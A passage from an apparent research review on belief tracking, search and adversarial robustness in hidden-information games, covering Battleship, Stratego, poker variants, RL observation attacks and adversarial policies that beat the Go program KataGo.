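On the first shot this is 100/(17 × 18), or about a third of a shot, while the length of random games has a standard deviation of 4.8 shots. A program would need about 6,000 random games to detect from first shots alone that hits are better than misses. Each of PPO's training rounds contained about 350. PPO learns faster than first shots alone would allow because it combines evidence from every shot, and hits are worth more later in the game. But hits are most valuable to a player who already knows how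 to follow them up, which the network can't do at first.

The amount of training looks especially small compared with that of a strong game program. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 163 million games of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. That is more than 7,000 times as many games as in each of Ahuja's first-stage runs, though Stratego is much harder than Battleship. The third-generation Battleship attackers had two and a half times as much training as regime A and improved by only 1.3 shots on UNIFORM. Further improvement would not necessarily be as slow, because each hit becomes more valuable as the network learns to exploit it.

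The training method matters as well as the amount of training. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* compares networks on a version of Battleship in which the player has to remember its own earlier shots. One PPO network with memory estimated future reward in two different ways, and training adjusted its memory to make the estimates agree. Over 30 runs, this network did significantly better than an ordinary PPO network with memory, although both received the same observations.

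### An experiment to separate the causes

The most informative test would train the same network to copy ProbMap. The network would play on UNIFORM, ProbMap would label each position with the shot it would take, and the network would learn to predict those labels. If the copy needed about 45 shots, the network's input and design would be good enough, and the original problem would be in the reinforcement learning.

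The tester could then continue training the copy with Ahuja's reward and discount. If it still needed about 45 shots, the difficulty would be in learning to play well from a random start. If it rose back towards 90, the training procedure would be making a good policy worse. Separate runs from scratch with no discount, a bonus for hits, a grid of sunk ships or 100 times as many games would show how much each change helps. Running ProbMap with and without information about sinkings would show how much that information improves its play.

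A failed copy would be harder to interpret. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) trained a network to imitate a language model at the card game Gin Rummy. The network's prediction error fell almost to zero, yet it won almost no games. It may have learned superficial cues that correlated with the language model's moves, or been too simple to reproduce the reasoning behind them. The Battleship test should therefore include a larger network and a convolutional one.

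### How much does search add to a strong network?

Stratego is a good place to measure this, because the network is strong without search. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It chooses a move as follows:

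1. A belief network, trained on games that the program played against itself, generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward up to 40 moves from these sampled positions. Its trained move network chooses the moves for both players.
3. A value estimate for the positions reached gives each candidate move an average score.
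4. The program raises the probabilities of moves with good scores, with a penalty for departing from the trained policy, and draws its move from the result.

Sokota and colleagues removed parts of this search and measured playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The last column converts each rating into an expected score against the network alone.

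| Version | Elo (95% interval) | Expected score against the network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2095 (2091–2100) | 50% |
| Full search | 2218 (2177–2266) | 67% |
| Full search, belief based on random play | 2148 (2108–2188) | 58% |
| Smaller search: 10 moves ahead, 200 playouts instead of 1,000 | 2169 (2153–2186) | 60% |
| Full search, no penalty for departing from the trained policy | 1733 (1701–1761) | 11% |

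Search helps, but the gain is far smaller than ProbMap's lead in Battleship. Search also takes about 1.26 seconds per move, about 300 times as long as the network alone.

The gain from search also depends on the belief. In the third row, the search treats the opponent's moves as random, so it gets little information from how a piece has behaved. The estimated gain falls from 123 points to 53, although the intervals for the two versions overlap slightly. Search with this crude belief still did better than no search in this test.

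Removing the penalty in step 4 weakened play much more. The playouts simulate the opponent using the program's own network. Without the penalty, the search exploited quirks of that network that other opponents did not share, and it played much worse than the network it was supposed to improve.

Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is an imperfect measure for Stratego, because good play is partly random and this can narrow the margins between players. Results from their other games also suggest that search gives a moderate benefit. In the card game dou dizhu, the network alone beat the previous best program by an average score of 0.152, and adding search raised the margin to 0.199. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, the network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though Niemeijer had the advantage of experience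 in the second match. Fifty games per version are too few to measure the improvement well.

Kubicek and colleagues tested the value of fresh calculation in a version of Battleship where both players hide ships and take turns firing. They first trained a policy called the blueprint, which is fixed before play begins. At each turn, one player then sampled hidden positions that fitted its observations and trained a copy of its network for 10 or 30 seconds on games starting from them, discarding the changes after the game. The opponent used a blueprint from a different training run and spent the same extra time per turn training it further on games played from the start.

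The player that trained on the current position won more than 80% of games. Both players used the same kind of network and the same learning method, so this supports the idea that calculating for the position at hand gives an advantage. The opponent had equal time but spent it training on the whole game, which would not necessarily make it much stronger, because even 100 turns of 30 seconds add only 50 minutes to the 72 hours of computing behind each blueprint. A short burst of training was much more useful when it concentrated on one position.

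An 80% win rate still implies a much smaller lead than ProbMap's. It would correspond to finishing about 11 shots earlier on average if each player's finishing time varied by about nine shots, as ProbMap's does. Kubicek and colleagues also tried a search that updates the policy once per turn, as Ataraxos does. It helped only a little in Battleship, so the benefit depends on how far the search can change the policy as well as on whether it uses beliefs.

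Grand and colleagues found a similar dependence on the strength of the original player. They tested language models on an 8 by 8 board, with at most 15 questions and 40 shots. They scored each game by F1, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship cells found. Llama-4-Scout, a relatively weak model, scored 0.367 on its own. The researchers added programs that tracked beliefs and used them to choose its questions and shots and to decide when to ask. This raised its score to 0.764, above the 0.716 that GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored unaided. On matched boards, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 0% to 67% against GPT-5 and from 8% to 82% against human players.

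Choosing the most informative of several proposed questions raised the weaker models' scores by only 0.02 to 0.03, because they still made poor use of the answers when choosing where to fire. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly when a belief-based program chose its questions or shots, perhaps because it was already doing something similar.

### When search loses to a trained policy

In Gin Rummy, Kelidari and colleagues found that a belief-based searcher was weaker than a trained network. Players draw and discard cards to form sets and runs, and can end a hand by knocking once the value of their unmatched cards is low enough. The researchers measured each program's win rate against the same rule-based expert, which none of the programs had trained against.

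Before each playout, the searcher dealt the unseen cards at random between the opponent's hand and the deck. A second version could see the true cards.

| Playouts per move | Search with hidden cards | Search with visible cards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 30 | 17% | – |
| 60 | 21% | – |
| 120 | 26% | 85% |

The best trained network won 34% of its games against the expert and 69% against the fair searcher (the version that could not see the cards) running 60 playouts per move. The network chose each move in 0.0003 seconds, while the searcher took one to two seconds.

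Kelidari and colleagues attribute the searcher's weakness to strategy fusion, an error that arises when a program solves each sampled position as if the hidden state were known, then averages the results. Suppose a player can take 0.6 points now or guess whether a face-down card is red or black, with both equally likely, for 1 point if right and nothing if wrong. The program guesses red in samples where the card is red and black in samples where it is black, so it values the guess at 1 point and turns down the 0.6. A real guess is worth only 0.5, because the player doesn't know which sample is real and can't match the guess to the card. More samples and perfectly accurate probabilities do not remove the error. The program would also assign no value to looking at the card, since it treats the card as already known in every sample.

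This error is harmless when a Battleship program chooses its next shot. Suppose $k$ ship cells remain and the program plans as if the layout will be revealed after it fires. Its estimated total is $k$ shots if it hits and $k+1$ if it misses. The average is $k + 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of a hit. The program therefore chooses the cell with the highest hit probability, as ProbMap does, even though its forecast of about 18 shots from an empty board is far too low.

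Ataraxos largely avoids the error in another way. During playouts, its move network chooses each player's moves using only what that player could observe, so the simulated players cannot act on hidden information.

Strategy fusion may not be the only problem in the Gin Rummy searcher. Dealing the unseen cards at random ignores what the opponent's draws and discards reveal, and the win rate was still rising at 120 playouts. Kelidari and colleagues say that the program used an information-set tree, which is designed to reduce strategy fusion by pooling results across different deals. How much of the weakness comes from strategy fusion therefore depends on details of the program. The version with visible cards doesn't isolate the effect of strategy fusion either, because seeing the cards also removes the uncertainty.

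Giving the hidden cards to a network had no such effect. Kelidari and colleagues retrained a network with the opponent's hand as an extra input, and it won 24.7% of games against the expert, compared with 25.5% for the ordinary version. The weaker language models also made no better moves when given extra information.

The expert does not track beliefs about the opponent's cards. It calculates exactly which arrangement of its own hand leaves the lowest unmatched total, then follows fixed rules for drawing, discarding and knocking. It beat every trained network in at least 65% of games. Like ProbMap, it has the rules of its game built in and makes an exact calculation at every move. These features may matter more than tracking beliefs when the competing networks are small and lightly trained.

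## Do belief-based searchers stay strong when the distribution shifts?

ProbMap needed only 4.8 more shots under SPREAD than under UNIFORM, and Particle Belief only 2.9 more. Both still needed far fewer shots than every network. But SPREAD is a fixed distribution that does not depend on how the searchers play. An opponent who knows how a searcher forms its beliefs can reduce its performance more, especially in games where the opponent keeps acting after the start.

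### A fixed shift and an opponent that adapts

In Battleship, SPREAD makes only the searcher's prior wrong. Each shot still removes false layouts, no matter which distribution the true layout came from. ProbMap's prior allows every legal placement, so it never rules out the true layout.

A hider with a copy of the program could do better than SPREAD. If ProbMap always breaks ties the same way, the length of its game depends only on the layout, so the hider can test layouts in advance and use the slowest. ProbMap's games vary by about nine shots around their average. If their lengths are roughly bell-shaped, the slowest of 1,000 random layouts would take about 29 more shots than average, six times the loss on SPREAD. The searcher can reduce this risk by randomising its firing plan, as the coin-tossing searcher does on the five-cell strip.

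In poker and similar games, the opponent's moves are evidence too, and they are less reliable than hits and misses. The probability of a history $h$ is a product of three factors:

$$P(h) = P_{\text{chance}}(h)\, P_{\text{self}}(h)\, P_{\text{opponent}}(h).$$

The rules determine the first factor and the searcher knows the second, but it has to assume a value for the third. Suppose an opponent's hand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the searcher assumes that the opponent bets every strong hand and a third of the weak ones. After a bet, it believes the hand is strong with probability 3/4. If the opponent starts betting every weak hand as well, the true probability is 1/2, but the searcher still believes it is 3/4, so it folds too often. More computing time doesn't help, because the error is in the assumption about how the opponent bets.

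Matching pennies with a doubled payoff for two tails shows how sharply play can depend on such a belief. Suppose player 1 is a searcher that believes player 2 chose heads with probability $p$. Its best move changes when $p$ crosses 2/3, so it always plays tails at 0.66 and always plays heads at 0.67. An opponent who knows which move it will play can keep its payoff at zero.

A searcher with an accurate belief can still be exploited. If player 2 really plays heads two thirds of the time, every choice earns player 1 the same amount, so nothing in the search favors the one unexploitable mixture. Suppose the searcher estimates $p$ from 100 fresh samples before each game and plays whichever move looks better. About half of its estimates fall on each side of 2/3, so it plays heads about half the time. An opponent who then always plays heads holds it to 0.5 per game, while the unexploitable mixture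 would have guaranteed it 0.67.

### Unsafe and safe search

A searcher usually replans only the rest of the game (the subgame) and relies on its blueprint elsewhere. It can't observe which history it is in, so it needs a way to choose starting histories for its simulated games.

Unsafe search always assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, and it samples possible game states with the probabilities this implies. Kubicek and colleagues note that this can produce a highly exploitable policy even when the blueprint is an equilibrium, because the real opponent may have played differently.

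In safe search, the resolving gadget adds an artificial decision for the opponent at the start of the subgame. In each possible private situation, the opponent can either continue into the subgame or stop and take a fixed payoff, equal to what a best response to the blueprint would earn from there. The program draws the starting histories using only chance and the searcher's own past moves, and the opponent's choices to stop or continue then determine how much weight each private situation gets. If a new policy does worse than the blueprint in some situation, the opponent continues in that situation, so the search must account for the weakness.

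In a matching pennies example, the blueprint tosses a fair coin. It earns player 1 an average of 0.5 if the opponent chose heads and 1 if the opponent chose tails, and these become the stopping payoffs. If player 1 plays heads more than half the time, an opponent who chose tails continues and loses less than 1; if player 1 plays heads less than half the time, an opponent who chose heads continues and loses less than 0.5. The opponent stops whenever continuing would mean a larger loss, so player 1 never gains from a change, and the search returns the fair coin. Unsafe search with a 70% belief that the opponent chose heads would always play heads. It would average 0.70 instead of the coin's 0.65 if the belief were right, but would earn nothing if the opponent had switched to tails.

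The example also shows that the gadget can be too restrictive. Playing heads two thirds of the time would raise player 1's guarantee from 0.5 to 0.67, but the gadget rules out this strategy because it lowers the payoff against tails from 1 to 0.67. That reduction is harmless, since the opponent could already hold the blueprint to 0.5 by choosing heads. Kubicek and colleagues describe an extension that uses this kind of slack but did not test it.

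The guarantee for the resolving gadget is

$$\text{exploitability}(\text{policy after search}) \le \text{exploitability}(\text{blueprint}).$$

It depends on several conditions:

- The subgame must include every history consistent with public information. When both sides hide ships in Battleship, the searcher has to plan even for layouts of its own fleet that it knows are false, because the opponent can't rule them out.
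- The stopping payoffs must equal the opponent's best-response values against the blueprint.
- The search must reach an equilibrium of the game with the gadget added.
- The player must follow the blueprint outside the subgame. A later search must start from the policy and values of the previous search.

Kubicek and colleagues' program meets these conditions only approximately. It trains for a few seconds per decision, which may be too short to reach an equilibrium. For the stopping payoff, it uses a network's estimate of what the opponent would earn if both players followed the blueprint. Earlier researchers had found that this less conservative choice worked better in practice.

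### A penalty for leaving the blueprint

A searcher can also limit the damage from a wrong belief by staying close to its blueprint. The program subtracts from each player's payoff a penalty of $\eta$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the blueprint. For example, consider a searcher in matching pennies that has a 70% belief in heads and uses the minimax policy as its blueprint. With no penalty, it always plays heads, which guarantees nothing. With $\eta = 0.05$, it plays heads 94% of the time and guarantees 0.13, and with $\eta = 0.2$, those figures are 77% and 0.47.

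Kubicek and colleagues prove a general bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the exploitability of the blueprint, added over both players, and let $\|R\|_\infty$ be the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign. If the players reach an equilibrium of the game with the penalties included, the exploitability of the resulting policies in the original game is at most

$$\varepsilon + \|R\|_\infty \sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}.$$

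The proof has two steps. First, the players can gain at most $\varepsilon$ in total by leaving the blueprint, so they accept a total divergence of at most $\varepsilon/\eta$. Second, a small divergence means the probabilities of the players' choices have changed little, which limits how much more a best response can win.

The numerical guarantee is weak unless the blueprint is nearly perfect. In matching pennies, the largest payoff is 2. With $\eta = 0.2$, the value Kubicek and colleagues used in their experiments, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the bound is about 1.28, while the worst possible pair of policies scores 2. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require a blueprint exploitability of about 0.0001. The theorem is more useful for explaining why a strong blueprint with a fixed penalty tends not to drift far.

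The bound also applies to a search over the whole game. If the search covers one subgame, with a fixed belief about earlier play, the theorem limits exploitability only within that subgame, and exploitability in the full game can rise further. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, limits the damage differently, by making one small update to its policy per move. The penalty allows the search to train for any length of time, as long as the blueprint remains the reference point throughout.

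### Exploitability before and after search

Kubicek and colleagues first tested these methods on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, starting from blueprints with exploitability below 0.02. Unsafe search stayed close to equilibrium when the reference point was fixed. When the reference point moved with the policy, as it does in their ordinary training, the policy drifted towards a best response to its assumed opponent and became exploitable. With the resolving gadget, exploitability rose at first because the network that made the opponent's stop-or-continue decisions started out random, then settled slightly above the blueprint's level.

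They then searched at every decision point in three small games and merged the results into one complete policy, so they could calculate its exploitability exactly. The games were Leduc poker, a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and Battleship on a 2 by 2 board with one two-cell ship. For each game they used three blueprints, taken near the start of training, in the middle and at the end.

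All the search methods made the weak blueprints less exploitable, and the resolving gadget reduced exploitability the most. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc poker, the gadget seemed to raise exploitability slightly, even with more time. The gadget's guarantee assumes an exact solution, so this result doesn't contradict it. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that searches early in the game stopped before reaching equilibrium and passed their errors to later searches. Sampling noise and inaccurate stopping payoffs probably contributed. The same noise matters less with a weak blueprint because search has larger flaws to correct.

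The ranking changed in larger games, where the researchers could measure only match results, and unsafe search often scored better than the resolving gadget. The gadget reduces the size of each training update when the opponent is likely to stop, so training with it may just have been slower. None of the opponents in these matches had trained to exploit the searcher, so the high win rates in Battleship don't show that unsafe search would do well against one that had.

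### Belief updates that evolved against particular opponents

A belief update can work well against familiar opponents but give no protection against a best response. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of search programs for 50 games, building on the programs that scored best. The opponents were standard bots at first and later the strongest programs from earlier rounds.

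For games with hidden information, one part of the code generated possible hidden states for the search to start from. The evolved versions treated an opponent's actions as clues to its cards or dice. Li, Schultz and colleagues report that this worked against the heuristic players in the evolving population. They then calculated exact exploitability (lower is better) in three small games. The evolutionary process had never used exploitability as a goal. Averaged over all search budgets and program versions, the evolved belief update lowered exploitability by 0.008 in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, but raised it by 0.059 in Leduc poker and 0.021 in Liar's dice.

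Because these averages hide a pattern, the next table covers only the programs whose other parts had all evolved. It shows how adding the evolved belief update changed their exploitability.

| Simulations per move | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.009 | −0.006 | +0.014 |
| 100 | −0.015 | +0.033 | +0.027 |
| 500 | −0.020 | +0.202 | +0.081 |
| 1,000 | −0.021 | +0.300 | +0.096 |

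In Leduc poker and Liar's dice, the harm was greatest at the largest search budget. At 1,000 simulations, exploitability in Leduc poker rose from 0.907 to 1.207, although the standard errors of 0.06 and 0.17 leave the size of the increase uncertain. With a larger budget, this kind of search settles more firmly on the move that looks best, so it may also act more firmly on a mistaken belief.

Li, Schultz and colleagues attribute the failure to deception. If the program assumes that a bet signals a strong hand, a best-responding opponent will bet with weak hands. Impossible hidden states are not the explanation, because automated checks rejected any update that produced states inconsistent with the player's observations. Kuhn poker fits the deception account less well, because the evolved update helped slightly there at every budget.

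The evolved search procedure, by contrast, transferred well. Without any evolved beliefs, it lowered exploitability in Leduc poker from 1.517 to 0.952 at 1,000 simulations. That is still far from equilibrium play. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for computing equilibria, reached 0.096 after 100 iterations.

### Beliefs as a defence against false observations

Belief tracking can also make a policy more robust, particularly when an attacker falsifies what the policy observes. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, track which states could be the true one, without assigning them probabilities. Suppose a robot on a line sees its position as 5, and the attacker can shift the reading by up to 2. Its true position is between 3 and 7, and after it moves one step right, between 4 and 8. If the next reading is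 9, the true position must also be between 7 and 11, which leaves only 7 and 8. The policy then takes the action with the best worst-case value over the remaining states.

Constructing this set requires assuming a limit on how large the error can be, but not which false reading the attacker prefers. Like the resolving gadget, it therefore does not rely on a model of the opponent's habits. The protection weakens in large environments, where Sun and Zheng replace the exact set with a neural network's predictions. They trained that network on games with random actions and random attacks, so a cleverer attacker might cause it to predict a set that excludes the true state. They describe designing an attacker that manipulates the belief as an open problem.

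In a simulated grid world with a strong attack on the observations, the method that combined a belief with worst-case action choice scored 176, compared with −53 for ordinary training. Worst-case choice alone scored −71, and the belief alone scored 46. The scores are averages over only ten episodes, and some varied widely. Sun and Zheng also didn't train the two partial versions from scratch. The version without the belief, for example, used a policy that had trained with one, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Without an attack, the combined method scored 163 and ordinary training 157, so the defence didn't visibly reduce ordinary performance in this environment.

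For video games, Sun and Zheng used an image-generating network to remove the attacker's changes from the screen. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent using only this cleaning scored 18.8 under a strong attack. Also choosing actions for the worst case raised the score only to 19.3. Without an attack, the combined method scored 19.9, slightly below the perfect 21 that an ordinarily trained agent scored.

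Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, do assume something about the attacker, but they use the belief only to train the policy. Their objective rewards high scores and penalises actions that look better in the observed state than in the states that are likely to be true. To estimate how likely a nearby state $s$ is when the policy observes $s_o$, they compute

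$$z(s) = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s_o)\,\|\,\pi(s))}{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s))}, \qquad b(s) \propto e^{z(s)},$$

where $\pi(s)$ gives the policy's action probabilities in state $s$ and $\nu(s)$ is a strong simulated attack from $s$. The score is high if replacing $s$ with $s_o$ would change the policy's behaviour about as much as the strong attack would. If a much more disruptive attack was available from $s$, a rational attacker would have used it, so $s$ is probably not the true state.

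Belaire and colleagues then trained new attackers against the finished policies. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, then the return against the trained attacker. The middle method adds an estimate of the worst-case return to the training objective but does not use a belief about the true state.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case-aware training | Belief-based training |
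|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 / 167 | 3,136 / 2,387 | 3,766 / 2,580 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 / −388 | 5,220 / 4,148 | 5,538 / 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 / 427 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,341 / 4,931 |
| Ant | 5,620 / −121 | 5,421 / 2,779 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

Belief-based training did better than worst-case-aware training on all four robots, with and without an attack. Compared with ordinary training, its return without an attack was 9% lower on Hopper, 4% lower on HalfCheetah, about equal on Ant and 7% higher on Walker2d. The trained attackers could choose attacks that the belief formula did not predict, so this is a stronger test than repeating the simulated attack used in training. The finished policy also uses only the current observation, so an attacker has no running belief to mislead. Each attacker trained for 500 episodes, and one trained for longer might do more damage.

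Beliefs can also help a team of players decide whom to trust. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained teams in which one member might be hostile. Each player used its own observations to estimate which teammate was hostile. In a battle from the video game StarCraft II, a team trained the same way but without these beliefs mistook a hostile unit's advance for help. Two damaged units fell back, leaving a third exposed, and the enemy destroyed it.

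The team with beliefs retreated and concentrated its fire effectively despite the hostile unit. Over a range of attacks, its average reward was 25% above the baselines in StarCraft and about 6% above them in two simpler games. It also withstood false observations, which were absent from its training. Li, Guo and colleagues trained the hostile player against the finished team, so that player could have learned to cooperate at first and betray its teammates later. But they allowed only one hostile player per game, so each belief had to cover only a few possibilities.

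## What did adversarial training do to Go programs?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board, so a Go program can't lose through a wrong belief about hidden pieces. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years, but their strength in ordinary games doesn't protect them from an opponent who has studied them. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers trained a series of weak players that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its defenders could stop the attacks they knew about, but new ones kept working.

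### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue. The size of the search is the number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 64 visits, a KataGo network from late 2023 already had a higher estimated rating than any human has reached.

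In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, so its search could predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

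The finished attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its training took between 10% and 14% as much computing as KataGo's, depending on the estimate. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs, because it had learned little besides one trick. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point beside it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, and that figure often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

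People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

These attacks are called cyclic because they involve a ring of stones. Rings are rare in ordinary play, so self-play gives the network few chances to learn to recognize when one is in danger.

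### A rule about passing

Before the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues had found an attack that took less compute to train. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones could not survive. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, then passed as well and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The attacker trained for 20 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

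The researchers responded by hard-coding a rule that let KataGo pass only when its remaining legal moves all lay in territory the opponent could never take. The passing attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games.

In ordinary games, the protected version won 456 of 1,000 against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The rule probably weakens play slightly, because a score as low as 456 would be rare if the two versions were exactly equal, although Wang and colleagues call them about equally strong. The scores correspond to a lead of about 30 Elo points for the original.

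The rule also seems to have helped against attacks it wasn't designed to stop. A simple scripted player that won almost half its games as White against the original did poorly against the protected version. A rule that applies in every position can remove a whole class of mistakes if somebody can define the class exactly, but nobody had such a rule for rings. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic attacker against the protected version, and it won 96% of games at 4,096 visits, almost the same as against the original.

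### Training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developer instead tried to teach the network about rings by starting some self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. These games made up 0.08% of self-play from December 2022, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players contributed more examples. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a network using 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

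In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a cyclic attacker that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. They also found a "gift" attack, which does not involve rings. In this attack, KataGo offers two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

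In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attackers to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games. The added positions are the likely cause, because the cyclic attacker had beaten every earlier network of this design that the researchers tested, and its win rate dropped once the positions were added.

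Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Training it from an older attacker took another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train the network it beat. It also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the previous attacker. So the weakness to large rings existed before the February update, which had repaired only the part of the problem that attackers had already found.

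The effect of this defence on KataGo's ordinary play is hard to isolate, because its public training run had no parallel version without the cyclic positions. Any loss of strength was probably small. Games from those positions made up only a few tenths of a percent of the total, so they displaced very little other practice, and KataGo's estimated rating at 64 visits rose by 16 points between December and May. Unusual starting positions can even improve ordinary play. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that self-play rarely reaches, including a difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger. A program that Tseng and colleagues trained without those positions lost a game to a professional largely because it misplayed that opening.

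### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran the alternating training loop described earlier, starting from the 2022 KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. The network played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Nine rounds produced a network called v9.

v9 did well against attackers it had already faced. It beat the eight earlier ones and, when it used 300 visits, lost only a few percent of games to the most recent. With very little search, it remained vulnerable even to attackers it had trained against.

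The researchers tested v9 against a new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate networks. They trained it from an early version of the original attacker, saved before that program had learned to exploit rings. The new attacker still found a cyclic attack. After using about 5% as much computing as v9, it won 81% of games against v9 at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* describes v9 as easy to attack unless it uses a lot of search.

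At 4,096 visits, the loop's own ninth attacker, which v9 never trained against, won 59% of games, compared with 4% for the fresh attacker. The ninth attacker had more training and had started from an attacker that already worked against strong networks. Testing v9 against only the fresh attacker would have badly overestimated its robustness.

The loop had already produced misleading results of this kind. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which could have made the networks look robust. But the ninth attacker later beat all of those networks, even when they used a lot of search, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies. Progress in attack training is also hard to extrapolate. The original cyclic attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deep search.

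All nine attackers exploited rings, but the details varied. Some left a large group inside the ring and others left a tiny one. Two built the inner group around positions where the players repeatedly recapture single stones. A person who can refute one of these attacks can refute them all by capturing the inner group in time. The networks did not generalize this way, so they needed new training for each new variation.

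The nine attackers also took far more computing to train than the nine defences, 5,114 GPU-days compared with 282. A developer can repair a known weakness with little computing, but finding the next one takes a long search.

### Where did the 115 Elo go?

v9 was weaker than its starting network in ordinary games. When the two played each other at 4,096 visits, the starting network won 66% of games, which corresponds to a lead of about 115 Elo. Tseng and colleagues put the loss at 107 Elo in their own rating estimate. A human opponent would never notice, because v9's estimated rating at this setting is still more than 1,100 points above the highest any human has achieved.

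The adversarial games may not have caused this loss, because other parts of the training changed at the same time. To keep the programming simple, Tseng and colleagues switched off many features of KataGo's usual training, including handicap games, random changes to the bonus points White receives for moving second, and branches that restart a game from an earlier position. They also trained under one set of rules, while KataGo normally trains under several. Such features add variety to the training games, so removing them could weaken a network even without adversarial games.

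v9 also trained with shallower search, using 300 visits per move, while KataGo's public run used at least 1,500 for the moves meant to teach the network which move to choose. KataGo's network learns to imitate the moves its search prefers, so deeper search gives it better examples.

A preliminary experiment gives better evidence about the effect of the adversarial games. Tseng and colleagues trained copies of the starting network on ten mixtures, in which self-play supplied between 25% and 99% of the data. When self-play supplied 80% or less, the network often became much weaker against its original version. When it supplied 95% or more, the network learned to resist the attacker more slowly. At 90%, the network learned quickly and showed no clear loss of ordinary strength, so the researchers chose that share for the full experiment. The other 10% of the data came from 18% of the games, because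 the network learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against an attacker.

Too much adversarial data can therefore reduce ordinary strength, but the share used for v9 did no obvious harm in the short test. That test lasted 25 million training steps, compared with 256 million for the nine rounds, so small losses could have built up later. The missing training features could also explain the whole 115 Elo. To find out, researchers would need to repeat v9's training with the same settings but only self-play games. Any loss that also appeared in that network would not be due to the adversarial games.

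### Does Go have a fundamental trade-off?

Tseng and colleagues say they chose Go partly because it has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and robust performance. This is correct for perfect play if the goal is simply to win. The rules forbid endless repetition, so every game ends, and White's bonus usually includes half a point, which rules out draws. One colour must therefore have a strategy that always wins, and a perfect player with that colour beats every opponent. With the other colour, every policy loses to a perfect opponent, so choosing the moves that work best against the usual opponents doesn't make the worst case any worse. A single policy can therefore have the best possible nominal and worst-case results, which means the performance frontier is a single point.

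The argument would not hold if the goal were to win by as many points as possible. A risky trap might gain more points than a sound move against a weak opponent but lose points against a strong one. In matching pennies, by contrast, the trade-off arises even for perfect players, because each has to choose without seeing the other's move.

No real program plays perfect Go, so the argument is of little use for predicting how much ordinary strength a program will lose in practice. A network has limited capacity and a limited number of training games, and the preliminary experiment shows that badly proportioned training can make it weaker. Tseng and colleagues say they were more willing than KataGo's developer to accept some loss of ordinary strength. Still, the argument means that such a loss comes from the network or its training, and that better methods could in principle avoid it.

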